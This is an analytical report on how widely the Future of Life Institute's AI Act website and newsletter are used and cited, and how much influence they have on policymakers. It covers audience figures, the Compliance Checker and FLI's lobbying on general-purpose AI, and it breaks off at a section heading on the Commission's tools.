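# How widely artificialintelligenceact.eu is used and how much it counts with policymakers, journalists and industry

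## The website, its owner and the size of its audience

artificialintelligenceact.eu is a website about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that also lobbies on the Act, owns and maintains it. The site offers the text of the law article by article, a questionnaire on legal duties, a set of guides and a fortnightly newsletter. It has no official status, although its address could easily pass for that of an EU body.

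The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring by governments, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It leaves most other uses largely alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Act as rules for both developers and deployers of AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the law on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026; it postponed some duties and added bans. The Act has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals (numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the rules). It is hard to read from end to end, so a site that breaks it up is clearly useful.

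### The owner and the tools

FLI was founded in 2014 and works to reduce extreme, large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It became widely known for a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in advanced AI development and drew more than 33,000 signatures, by the count in FLI's *Annual Report 2023*. Its money comes mostly from a few large gifts. According to FLI's *Annual Report 2024*, Elon Musk provided seed funding for its first grant programme, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a major unconditional donation in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. In 2024 FLI took in about $85,000 and spent $17.4 million, including $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy. The endowment covered the shortfall. Because FLI has no advertisers, it doesn't have to produce credible audience figures for them, which makes the site's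 audience harder to measure.

FLI expanded to the EU in 2021 by hiring Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. The site's earliest posts date from that summer. *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021) was posted on 27 August, four months after the Commission proposed the law. Uuk announced the new site in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He listed its contents as the main text, the annexes, some analyses and the latest developments, and hoped it would serve both the general public and people who followed the regulation closely. In a forum post of January 2022, Brakel and Uuk included the website in FLI's EU work, along with its position paper on the Act. The site was almost three years old when the law entered into force, and four when the Commission opened its own information platform in October 2025.

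When people mention the site, most probably mean the FLI Explorer. It gives each article its own page, with links to related provisions and a short AI-generated summary. FLI's change log for the tool begins in February 2024, when the text was still a draft, and FLI loaded the Official Journal version that July. In spring 2026, FLI announced a rebuilt Explorer in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, with a test version at a separate address. The new tool covers all 24 official EU languages, lets readers compare language versions side by side and adds documents such as the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for makers of general-purpose models.

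The FLI Compliance Checker is a questionnaire, also available as a printable flowchart, FLI's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025). An organisation fills it in once for each AI system it uses. The first question is whether the system meets the Act's definition of an AI system. After that, an answer can lead to another question, add a legal duty to the user's list, change the user's legal status, or end the questionnaire because the Act does not apply. FLI promises a result in ten minutes. The site's homepage, FLI's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, recommends the tool to small firms and startups and warns that it is a simplification and still a work in progress.

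Besides these two tools, the site offers guides for small businesses and staffing agencies, explanations of the Act's transparency rules and whistleblower protections, overviews of national authorities, and notices of jobs at the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces part of the Act. FLI asks visitors which resources they need and says it has produced many of them in response, sometimes within a week or two.

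### Five things that are easy to confuse

A site like this can count in five different ways. *Reach* is how many people see the site or its newsletter. *Citation* is a link or reference to it in someone else's text. *Reliance* is using it for a task, such as working out a company's legal duties. *Authority* means people accept it as a correct source for what the law says, though only the Official Journal text is legally binding. *Influence* means it changed what someone decided or wrote.

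Suppose a journalist writes about banned uses of AI and links to the site's page for Article 5, which contains the bans. The link is a citation. If the journalist also took the wording of a ban from the page, that is reliance, and if the editor accepts that wording without checking the official text, the page has some authority in that newsroom. Ten thousand readers may follow the link, which is reach. Even so, it is possible that no official in Brussels has read the page and that no decision has changed. Conversely, some compliance officers run every new product through the Checker and never mention it in public. They rely heavily on the site but would not show up in a count of links.

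Influence is the hardest of the five to establish, because it requires some idea of what the person would have done without the website. Reach should be the easiest, since any website's owner can count its visitors.

### More than 150,000 users a month

The main audience figure comes from FLI. In August 2026, a request for feedback on both the homepage and the Explorer page, FLI's *The AI Act Explorer*, included the statement that the site "is used by more than 150k users every month". FLI does not date the statement, name a measuring tool or define a user.

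In web analytics, a "user" is usually a browser or a device. The software stores a cookie, a small file containing a random number, in each visitor's browser and counts the different numbers it records in a month. Someone who reads Article 6 on a phone and again on a laptop therefore counts as two users, as does someone who deletes cookies between two visits. Apple's Safari browser deletes many such cookies after seven days, so a reader who returns every ten days can be counted as a new user each time. Automated programs that load pages in a real browser may also be counted, though analytics tools filter out the ones they detect.

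The count can also miss visitors. The site's cookie notice makes statistics optional, so people who refuse are left out if the software respects their choice. This could lower the count considerably. If 60% of visitors agreed, to use an invented rate, a count of 150,000 would represent 250,000 browsers. Colleagues who share a computer also count as one user. Nobody outside FLI can tell whether the upward or downward errors are larger without knowing its settings, so it is safest to read the figure as an order of magnitude. It suggests a hundred thousand or more browsers a month, belonging to a somewhat different number of people.

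The number of different users in a year lies somewhere between 150,000, if the same browsers return every month, and 1.8 million, if no browser ever comes back in a later month. The monthly figure isn't enough to narrow this range. A site about a law with staggered deadlines probably has both lawyers who return every week and people who look up one rule and never need it again.

The monthly traffic figure of 150,000 may also be out of date, as other fixed texts by FLI on this site have been. FLI's *About us* still calls the AI Act a "proposed" law, and the newsletter's subscriber count on the site stayed the same for at least a year while the list grew. Mailing lists mostly grow, so an old subscriber count tends to be too low, but monthly traffic can also fall, for instance after a deadline passes or a competing site opens, so an old traffic figure can be too high or too low.

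FLI's 2024 annual report gives no usage figures for the Explorer or the newsletter, though FLI's leaders write in it that the Explorer is becoming "an indispensable resource", and it elsewhere calls the newsletter "trusted". For other projects, it reports more than 180 entries in a contest about superintelligence and nearly 4,000 signatures on an open letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Annual reports are selective, so the omission need not mean that traffic was low. Still, "indispensable" comes from a letter to supporters and is much weaker evidence of use than the number on the website.

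### Subscribers to the newsletter

Published subscriber figures for the newsletter appear to conflict. The site's sign-up box gave over 40,000 in July 2026, and the same wording appears in a July 2025 copy of a page from the site's language section (Jones 2024, *Estonian*). Risto Uuk's undated author biography at the online magazine Tech Policy Press (*Risto Uuk*) and his speaker page for the European Angel Summit conference (*Risto Uuk*) both give over 45,000. On 16 September 2025, Uuk wrote on Bluesky that issue 86 had just gone out to more than 47,000 subscribers worldwide. By May 2026, his FLI staff page (*Risto Uuk*) gave over 50,000.

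These figures are consistent when put in date order. The list had passed 40,000 by July 2025, stood at 47,000 that September and had passed 50,000 by May 2026. In the summer of 2026 FLI was still publishing both 40,000 and 50,000 for the same list, because different people updated different pages at different times or not at all. "Over 40,000" is still true of a list of 50,000. The Bluesky post gives the best figure, because Uuk tied it to one issue on one day. The current size of the list is over 50,000.

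FLI also has a general newsletter, which covers all its work and is easily confused with the AI Act newsletter. The general newsletter had 40,000 subscribers in 2023, according to that year's annual report, and FLI now advertises more than 70,000. Neither figure refers to the AI Act newsletter, though the sign-up box on the AI Act site happens to show the same number as the 2023 report.

Many newsletter subscribers also stop opening the issues they receive, and old addresses stay on the list after their owners change jobs. The usual check is the open rate, the share of recipients who open an issue, but it is unreliable because some mail programs load every message automatically. The online archive of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* publicly shows how many likes each issue received. Of the twelve issues from July to December 2025, eleven had between 11 and 24 likes, and one, on whether the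 EU would pause the Act, had 163. Issue 86, which went to more than 47,000 addresses, had 19, or about one for every 2,500 subscribers. Hardly anyone who reads a professional newsletter by email clicks through to like it, so these counts are a poor measure of how many people read an issue. They are still a reason not to assume that all 50,000 subscribers are attentive readers.

Adding the newsletter's subscribers to the site's monthly users would probably count many people twice. The newsletter is also on a different domain, run by the publishing service Substack, so FLI's figure of 150,000 may or may not include visits to it.

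### Estimates from outside

The available third-party traffic estimates are no use for checking FLI's figure. Similarweb's *artificialintelligenceact.substack.com* (2026) covers the newsletter's domain in April 2026, not the main site, and gives no visit total or rank. Its other figures look unreliable. Similarweb puts the average visit at 17 seconds and 3.67 pages, with about 60% of visitors leaving after one page. The other 40% would then have to open more than seven pages each, in well under a minute. People do not read a policy newsletter like that, and the most likely explanation is that Similarweb had very few visits to work from. It marks the data as estimates and invites site owners to replace them by connecting their own analytics.

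Statvoo's *Artificialintelligenceact.eu*, an automatic report on the main site, estimates 259 visitors a day. That is about 7,800 over thirty days, roughly a nineteenth of FLI's figure of 150,000. The same report ranks the site 29,751st in the world, which is strikingly high for so few visitors. A nearby entry in the ranking is awsdns-53.org, a domain that belongs to Amazon's name servers, which turn web addresses into numerical ones. People do not visit such a domain, so the rank probably reflects how often computers look a domain up, and the visitor figure probably follows from some formula. The report also projects two different yearly advertising revenues for the site, $63,147 and $58,822. Its visitor estimate is too unreliable to count as evidence for or against FLI's figure.

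Sounder methods are used in rankings such as Tranco, which researchers compile from several popularity lists, and Cloudflare Radar, which draws on domain lookups through one large network company. But a domain's rank does not show how many people visit it. FLI could settle much of the question by publishing a year of monthly traffic totals, with the name of the analytics tool and its consent settings.

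### How readers find the site

Most of the audience probably comes from search engines. Uuk's biography at Tech Policy Press describes the site as "one of the top hits" for anyone who searches for the AI Act, and his biography at European Angel Summit says much the same. Contributors usually write their own biographies, so both descriptions probably come from Uuk, who founded the site. Search results also differ by country, language and date. The claim is still plausible, because the site has several advantages.

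The site's name helps people find it. Apart from the missing spaces, "artificialintelligenceact" is exactly what a person looking for the law might type. How much a search engine favours such a match is uncertain, but people scanning a page of results will notice it, and the .eu ending adds to the impression that they have found the right place. (FLI states on the Explorer page that the site has no association with the European Union.) Starting early also helped, because other websites had almost three years to link to the site before the law passed and companies began to look for it. Search engines treat links as a sign that a page is worth showing.

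The way FLI divided up the text probably matters more than either. People with a practical problem tend to search for a particular rule, such as "AI Act Article 50", and the Explorer has a separate page for that article. It has 306 such pages in English alone, one for each article, recital and annex, and each can turn up in a search on its own. A single document containing the whole regulation can turn up only as one page.

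Visitors who arrive this way may know nothing about FLI and may never see the homepage. Some will read one paragraph and leave within a minute, but each counts as much in the monthly total as a lawyer who spends the afternoon on the site.

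## Citation and use by journalists, lawyers, researchers and companies

Nobody appears to have counted citations of artificialintelligenceact.eu systematically. The closest available count is of mentions of the law itself. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for mentions of the AI Act up to September 2026. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, datasets and apps, 1,394 (0.033%) mention the Act. They searched for phrases such as "AI Act" and the regulation's number, so they would have missed a card whose only reference to the law was the site's address, which runs its three words together. Their data are public, and someone could quickly search those 1,394 cards for the address, but the result would cover only one platform.

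The remaining evidence is individual examples, which show what people cite the site for but not how often. They also overrepresent researchers, who have to list their sources.

### What people cite the site for

There is no confirmed example of a news outlet citing or using the site from 2024 to 2026. A few probably exist, but a reporter covering a vote in Parliament can quote press releases and politicians and may not need the text of the law. The closest case is a link to the site's homepage on the link-shortening domain of O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books. Publishers use such links to send readers to further material, so somebody at O'Reilly probably recommended the site as an introduction to the Act. The homepage was slightly outdated in a copy from about March 2024, where FLI still told readers that the Act was in negotiations, although the negotiators had reached agreement the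 previous December.

Lawyers have reasons not to cite the site even if they use it. Legal writing normally calls for the official source, and law firms publish their own guides to attract clients. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, a 2025 article by Kaminski and Selbst in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, cites the Official Journal for the text of the law. The law firm Pillsbury has a long online guide to the Act with no visible reference to FLI's site, and no other firm's guide has been confirmed to cite it. Any of these writers could still have read the law in the FLI Explorer without citing it.

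On 14 March 2024, the day after Parliament approved the Act, the law professor Larry Catá Backer posted *The Control of the Self and the Autonomous Virtual Collective Self* (2024) on his blog. It reproduces at length the "high-level summary" of the law by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), next to Parliament's press release, but neither Backer's introduction nor the summary names FLI. Two months later, his post *Useful Resources from the Future of Life Institute (FLI)* (2024) credited the institute and recommended its Explorer to readers interested in the Act, which then ran to 458 pages in English with its annexes. The post also said which draft the Explorer contained.

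The summary in the March post wrongly gives the threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models as 10<sup>25</sup> floating point operations (basic calculations) "per second". The Act counts the total number of calculations used to train a model, not their speed. The threshold is correct in FLI's own questionnaire. People who read the copy will not see any corrections FLI later made on its site.

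Academic papers provide the firmest examples, because anyone can check their references. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, cites the site's page for Recital 172, a paragraph on whistleblower protection. The site has a separate page for each recital, so the link takes readers straight to the passage. FLI's rebuilt Explorer also lets people link to a single paragraph.

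Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) relied on the site more heavily in *The EU AI Act*. Their ten-step compliance plan for hospitals takes the AI Act as its main legal basis, and they cite FLI's site for the Act. They cite EUR-Lex, the EU's official database, for two other EU laws, on medical devices and data protection, so they evidently knew where to find the official text and probably used FLI's site for convenience. They also list the FLI Compliance Checker among their research tools, under the mistaken name "Official EU AI Act Compliance Checker". The paper's affiliations include a Belgrade law firm, Zunic Law, and a Swiss company, Wemedoo, so it is also the best confirmed example of lawyers and companies citing the site.

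Even this citation does not prove close reading of the site. The paper several times gives Article 52 as the rule on labelling AI-generated content, which was its number in earlier drafts. In the final law, the rule is in Article 50. The Explorer has had the final text since July 2024, so the wrong number probably came from an older source.

These authors cite the site for the wording of the law, a summary or the questionnaire, not for FLI's opinions, so their citations don't imply that they agree with what FLI wants from the law.

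### The Compliance Checker, step by step

Using the site for compliance work shows more reliance on it than citing it does, because mistakes can lead to large fines. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

FLI's flowchart of July 2025 begins with the Act's definition of an AI system, which is roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Users must judge for themselves whether their software meets it. For example, software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants clearly does if it was trained on past hiring decisions. It may not if it only adds up points for keywords that a recruiter chose, because Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

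Next, the company has to choose its role. It is a "provider" because it developed the software and sells it under its own name, and the employers who buy the software are "deployers". Pillsbury assigns the same roles in an almost identical example in its guide. This answer puts a first duty on the company's list, AI literacy, which means making sure its staff know enough about AI. If the company also ranks its own job applicants with the software, it is a deployer too and must fill in the questionnaire a second time. If a staffing agency sells the software under its own brand, it becomes the provider of that version, and the company has to give the agency information and access.

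Most of the outcome depends on the questions about risk. The company can say no to two lists of regulated products, which include cars, aircraft, toys, lifts and medical devices. On a list of sensitive uses taken from Annex III, it ticks employment. However, a system on this list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. A company whose customers make the final choice could easily persuade itself that this exception applies. But FLI notes under the question that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess things such as a person's work performance, and ranking applicants is a clear case. The company should therefore answer "Yes", and its software is high-risk.

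A hurried user could miss that note. Ticking "No" leads to a much shorter list of duties: register the system in an EU database, write down why it poses no significant risk, and show this assessment to the authorities on request. The flowchart does warn that a company can be fined if an authority finds the system misclassified.

In its remaining answers, the company says that it sells in the EU, so the Act applies to it. The software is not a general-purpose model, and it is neither military nor purely for research. It performs none of the banned functions, although it might if it judged applicants' emotions from video interviews. It has no chatbot for applicants, so the company has no duty to tell them that they are dealing with AI. The company's final list has two entries, AI literacy under Article 4 and the provider obligations under Article 16.

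Article 16 involves much more work than it appears to. Providers of high-risk systems need a risk management process, rules for their training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for customers and a way for people to oversee the system. They must also run a quality management system, put the software through a conformity assessment before selling it, sign a declaration, add the CE mark, register in the EU database and keep the paperwork for ten years. This is a large project for a company of five, which learns from ten minutes with the questionnaire only that the work is required.

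The company would also need to know when the duties begin, and the result could mislead it. In August 2026, FLI's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, the page with the online form, still relied on the June 2024 text, although the Digital Omnibus had by then postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027–2028. The page also gave €40 million as the highest fine for banned practices, a figure from Parliament's negotiating position. The maximum in the final law is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

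### How good the results are

Researchers have tested the tool on almost exactly this case. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 such tools and ran the eight questionnaires among them through six scenarios, one of which was a provider of software for screening CVs. They refer to FLI's tool by a code, but its name, its non-profit owner and its 150,000 monthly users identify it. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, a separate tool with the same name, was also in the test. (They quote a Similarweb estimate of 344,000 visits to FLI's tool in May 2026, presumably for the whole site, which is compatible with FLI's user figure.)

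FLI's tool was one of the three strongest overall, and Tao and colleagues credited it with showing users how its logic works. Its reports were weaker. Obligations made up two-thirds of the text, and the reports neither stated the user's role nor gave legal reasons for the result. A manager at the Lisbon company who opened the report a year later could see that the software was high-risk, but not that profiling was the reason.

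About 59% of the sentences in its reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with an average of 65% across the eight questionnaires. Some hedging is right, because a questionnaire cannot cover every fact about a system, but Tao and colleagues object that the reports often fail to separate doubts the user could resolve from uncertainty in the law itself. They conclude that the current tools are useful only for early orientation and may create "a false sense of compliance". They entered all the answers themselves, and no companies took part, so the study is good evidence about the quality of the tools but does not cover what companies do with the results.

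The tool's change log gives another reason for caution. FLI added the AI literacy duty on 15 April 2025, although the duty had applied since February. Until July 2025, the tool could also list high-risk obligations for importers and distributors whose systems were not high-risk. Anyone who saved a result in March 2025 may therefore still have a wrong or incomplete list. The printed flowchart also seems to contain a mistake. Read literally, it sends makers of high-risk medical devices and toys to an exemption that the Act reserves for products such as vehicles and aircraft. This mistake does not affect the Lisbon company, and the online form may not contain it.

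### Practitioners who have worked on the tool

FLI credits Tomas Bueno Momcilovic, a researcher at the German research institute Fortiss, with stress-testing the Checker's logic, and Citadel AI, a Japanese company that sells tools for testing AI systems, with translating it into Japanese. Citadel AI presumably expected people to use the translation, since translating a long legal questionnaire takes work and the Act can apply to Japanese companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The credits include no usage figures for Japan and no results from the stress test.

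FLI's FAQ also explains how other websites can integrate the tool. They can link to it, using pictures FLI supplies, or embed the form in a page. FLI marks embedding as "not recommended" because embedded forms can be difficult to use on phones and add cookies to visitors' devices, but it maintains a separate version that it describes as "freely available for embedding on other websites". Website owners may well have asked for this option, though FLI may have written the FAQ entry only because it expected the question. FLI does not say how many websites have embedded the form. The printed flowchart is free to share as long as nobody charges for access, so copies may circulate inside companies without producing any visits to the site.

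This is decent evidence that some professionals take the tool seriously, but it does not show how many firms have acted on a result. FLI stores a user's answers only if the user asks for the results by email. It could count those emails but has not published a number. Even a completed questionnaire might come from a student, a consultant or someone curious about how the tool works.

A company's later behaviour would not reveal much either. A company prompted by the website to write a risk management file has no reason to mention the site in it, and there is little behaviour to observe because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Public statements also provide little evidence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that developers who mention the Act on Hugging Face mostly write about who is responsible for complying, and seldom about how they comply. A survey asking companies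 how they had classified their systems and what they did next would be far more useful.

FLI recommends that users of the Checker "seek professional legal advice and follow national guidance", and the flowchart suggests consulting a lawyer about a difficult question on product testing. A company that takes this advice will base its decision on what the lawyer concludes, so even its managers may find it hard to say how much the Checker contributed.

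## Readership and influence among policymakers

In the newsletter's sign-up box, for instance under Uuk's first post, FLI makes its boldest claim about the site's standing, that the newsletter is "the go-to resource for EU policymakers on the AI Act". The only figure it gives there is the total number of subscribers, which reveals almost nothing about readership among officials. Even if all 720 members of the European Parliament subscribed, they would make up less than 1.5% of a list of 50,000. A newsletter with only 500 readers could still matter a great deal in Brussels if those readers were influential officials.

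FLI could easily test the claim. Staff of the EU institutions have email addresses ending in europa.eu, so counting those on the list would give a minimum number of subscribers from the institutions. A survey could ask officials which source on the Act they open first, which is roughly what "go-to" means. FLI does not appear to have published such a count or survey. Part of the wording probably dates from before the law passed, since the box and the site's "About us" page still call the Act "proposed". The claim was more plausible then, because the text kept changing and the Commission had not yet opened its information platform.

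### Citations by public bodies

Citations in official papers would also support the claim. The one confirmed example is *Regulating AI*, published in June 2025 by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares non-partisan research for the US Congress. The paper links to EUR-Lex for the text of the Act as a whole and to FLI's site for particular points. It cites FLI's timeline for the statement that the last steps of implementation run until 2030, the Article 99 page for a passage on penalties, and the Chapter VI page for a passage on support for innovation, such as "sandboxes" in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.

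The CRS researchers seem to have linked to the Article 99 page more to direct readers there than to use it as a source. They give the lowest tier of fines as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover, citing a law firm's guide. Article 99 sets the percentage at 1%, so checking the page they had just linked to would have corrected the figure. They name FLI only in the footnote for the timeline. The other two footnotes give only a heading and the web address, so a congressional aide might not realise that a lobby group runs the site.

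There is no confirmed citation of the site by an EU institution or a European government, although nobody seems to have searched their documents systematically. A close counterpart to the American report is the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026. The research service links to EUR-Lex for the Commission's proposal, the final law and the Digital Omnibus, and credits the Commission's service desk as a source for the dates in its chart. In a paper describing its consultations on the Act, the European Commission also refers readers to its service desk.

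Timing explains some of this difference. The service desk opened four months after the CRS report, and the American researchers might choose the official timeline today. EU officials also have a reason not to cite the site, since it would look odd for Parliament to cite a lobby group on the contents of a law it passed. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence about what officials read, but it does mean that the "go-to" claim rests on FLI's word.

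### What an official gets from the newsletter

Each issue of the newsletter is a short digest. FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #93*, probably from January 2026, has six items and fewer than 1,000 words. It opens with an official step, the first draft of a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. It reports that the drafters worked from 187 written submissions and three workshops, and that comments were due by 23 January.

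The other five items summarise work published by others. One covers an editorial in the journal *Nature* that calls for AI laws in every country. Two cover news reports, one by Euractiv on a proposed EU icon for deepfakes and one by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on the year ahead. Another covers a guide to assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights, written by two rights organisations, the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The last covers a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs of what the Act means for carmakers.

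The officials running the code of practice would have found little news in FLI's newsletter. It is more useful to people who follow the Act alongside many other subjects, such as an MEP's assistant or a civil servant in a small ministry. Price may matter to some of them, because Politico and Euractiv both reserve part of their coverage for paying subscribers. In issue 101, for example, FLI summarised a Politico report on failed talks about delaying the Act, including the main point of disagreement, the rules for machinery and medical devices. The EU institutions can afford subscriptions, so the newsletter probably saves their staff time rather than money.

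Condensing can also omit important details. The item on carmakers in issue 93 gives August 2026 as the start of the key high-risk rules without mentioning that the Commission had already proposed to postpone them. The newsletter had covered the expected delay in November's issue 90, but a reader who missed that issue would have come away with a date that was already in doubt.

### FLI's lobbying on general-purpose AI

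Most of the evidence of influence on the law concerns FLI rather than its website. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* was published on 4 August 2021, about three weeks before the site's first post. One of FLI's main demands in the following years was that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. The Commission had based its draft on each system's intended use, which suits CV-screening software but not a model that can write poems, code and medical advice.

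On 21 March 2022 Max Tegmark, FLI's president, addressed a European Parliament hearing by video link. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that he asked for general-purpose systems to meet the Article 15 requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, at a time when the draft text would have exempted them. Two months later France, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, proposed bringing such systems into the law. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position". The two positions did overlap, but that doesn't establish that FLI changed any French official's mind.

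The Council adopted part of the idea. In late 2022 it proposed that some high-risk requirements should also apply to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. In July 2023, for the final negotiations, FLI (2023) asked lawmakers to close a loophole that would have let providers avoid the rules by declaring that nobody should use their systems for high-risk purposes. It also called for a new EU agency, an "AI Office", to coordinate enforcement and consult civil society.

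That November the talks stalled because France, Germany and Italy opposed including foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. France had backed FLI's position eighteen months earlier, and its reversal suggests that FLI never had a strong influence on French policy. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that covered these models.

FLI got much of what it wanted, though in a different form. Tegmark had asked for an existing article to apply to general-purpose models, but the final law gives them their own chapter, and the AI Office is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency. On his staff page, FLI credits Uuk with having "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. This claim is modest and probably true, but many others could make it. For example, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, led a policy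 brief against exempting general-purpose AI. The brief had more than 50 signatories, and people from several other organisations, including the Mozilla Foundation, helped write it.

Events also contributed to the change. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent essay hostile to the law, puts much of the blame on the release of ChatGPT a week before the Council was due to settle its draft. It cites Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter, who recalled "enormous time pressure" and talk of apocalypse, and it mentions FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But ChatGPT can't explain everything, because the French proposal came half a year before its release. FLI was already among those pressing for the change by then, which is the best argument that its lobbying made some difference.

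No known account credits artificialintelligenceact.eu with a change in the law. FLI did not do so even in its newsletter on the December deal, *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), which attributed the outcome to pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organisations and "many others". FLI listed its own contributions as an op-ed by Uuk and the FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a commentary in Barron's, a webpage arguing for robust regulation and a table comparing the main proposals. It mentioned the AI Act site only afterwards, as the place to follow the remaining technical work and votes.

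The site could still have helped indirectly. An adviser who had read Uuk's newsletter for two years might have been more willing to meet him and better prepared for the meeting. Uuk also sits on an AI advisory board to the Estonian government, though his policy research alone could have earned him that seat. Only the officials concerned could say whether the site helped Uuk gain access, and none has done so in a published interview.

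### A publisher with a stake in the law

On its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, FLI presents the website together with its lobbying work, including position papers, consultation responses and a manifesto for the 2024–2029 Commission. FLI writes that its policy team set up the site and that the position paper explains how the Act "can be improved".

Lobbyists need officials to trust them, and on a generous reading FLI earns that trust by doing tedious work that benefits everyone, such as splitting a long regulation into linked pages and summarising the news every other Monday. This only works if the material is reliable, because an official who caught FLI distorting the text of the law would stop using the site and probably stop taking FLI's calls. The site's notices of jobs at the AI Office fit this reading. One banner advertised 40 new posts for enforcing the Act,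 which helped the Commission to recruit and also served FLI's interest in strong enforcement.

A sceptic would object that an interested party is choosing what officials and the public see first. There is much more room for slant in the newsletter than in the text of the law, which anyone can compare with the Official Journal. The newsletter's editor picks six items out of hundreds and decides how to condense an argument and which caveats to drop. Readers who rely on the digest because they lack time are the least likely to open the originals.

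Issue 93 has a mild example. Its summary of the *Nature* editorial ends with "Let 2026 be the year we reach consensus on this", and its CGTN item warns that without proper enforcement "we may have wonderful legislation without any effects". In the newsletter, neither sentence is in quotation marks or attributed to anyone. They probably come from the editorial and from someone CGTN interviewed, but they read as the newsletter's own opinion, and FLI would agree with both. The same CGTN item clearly attributes the opposing view, that the Act holds back innovation, to "critics". This may just be hasty editing.

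Of the twelve issues that Uuk published between July and December 2025, nine led with a step or statement by the Commission or the European standards bodies, or with rules taking effect. The other three led with concerns about GPT-5's compliance with the Act, concerns about people's relationships with chatbots, and President Trump's plan to deregulate AI, which the blurb described as putting "American supremacy over risks". None led with a company's complaint about the cost of compliance. This is a slight lean, but twelve issues are too few to be strong evidence.

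The newsletter also shows signs of balance. Issue 88 led with the Commission's launch of its service desk and information platform, which compete directly with FLI's site. FLI's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* leads with Parliament's vote to postpone the high-risk rules, by 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions, and gives the supporters' reason that guidance and standards need more time. FLI has pressed for a stricter law and presumably did not welcome the delay. Two weeks later, The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) led its hundredth issue with the views of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, on an action plan that has "simplification" among its five pillars. Issue 99 describes the planned changes to the Act as proposals to "simplify" it, while issue 101, following Politico, calls them a "rollback". This variation suggests that the editor does not follow a strict party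 line.

There is no documented case of FLI misstating the law to suit its position, and the mistakes already described in the Checker and the summary look like ordinary errors. Someone could examine the newsletter more rigorously by sorting a year of its items by whether they favour stricter or looser rules, then comparing the result with Politico's and Euractiv's coverage from the same weeks.

FLI discloses that it owns the site, putting its name in the footer and at the top of each newsletter. The footer also gives FLI's number in the EU's transparency register, the public database of organisations that lobby the institutions. Some readers look into the owner. *EU AI Act*, an undated set of online notes on AI ethics, recommends the site as very detailed and useful, but warns that much of FLI's funding comes from Vitalik Buterin's endowment. A more relevant warning for policymakers would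 be that FLI lobbied for the rules on general-purpose models that its site now explains.

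## The website compared with the official sources of the law

Readers who distrust a lobbyist's copy of the law can check it against the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The text published there has legal authority, so courts and regulators apply it, and any copy that differs from it is wrong. A copy can still gain practical authority when people use it without checking. The hospital researchers who cited FLI's site for the AI Act gave it this kind of authority. A website earns practical authority by being easy to use and usually right, and can lose it by not being updated when the law changes.

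### No single binding text

Until July 2026, a lawyer could find the whole AI Act in one binding document. The Digital Omnibus then amended it through a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. The new regulation consists largely of editing instructions. One deletes paragraph 5 of Article 10, and a reader needs the original Act to see what that paragraph said.

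EUR-Lex lists the Act and the amendment as separate regulations, each in 24 languages. It also offers a consolidated text that includes the changes, but only for convenience. Even on EUR-Lex, therefore, no single text of the current Act has legal force.

Private publishers quickly supplied such copies. The law firm Osborne Clarke had a marked-up version, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ready on 30 July, three days after the amendment took effect. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, highlighted the new passages in green. Michael Veale, a scholar of technology law, made his own version, *AI Act as amended by Omnibus*, because "it's really hard to read EU law when it's amended" and official versions take "ages".

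He may have been right about the wait. The official consolidated text is dated 27 July, but a EUR-Lex search from 15 August still listed the amendment with the consolidated version of July 2024, which weakly suggests that the newer version wasn't online yet. The newer version existed by about early September, when *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, on the private website Eduverse, quoted from it.

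### The Commission's own tools

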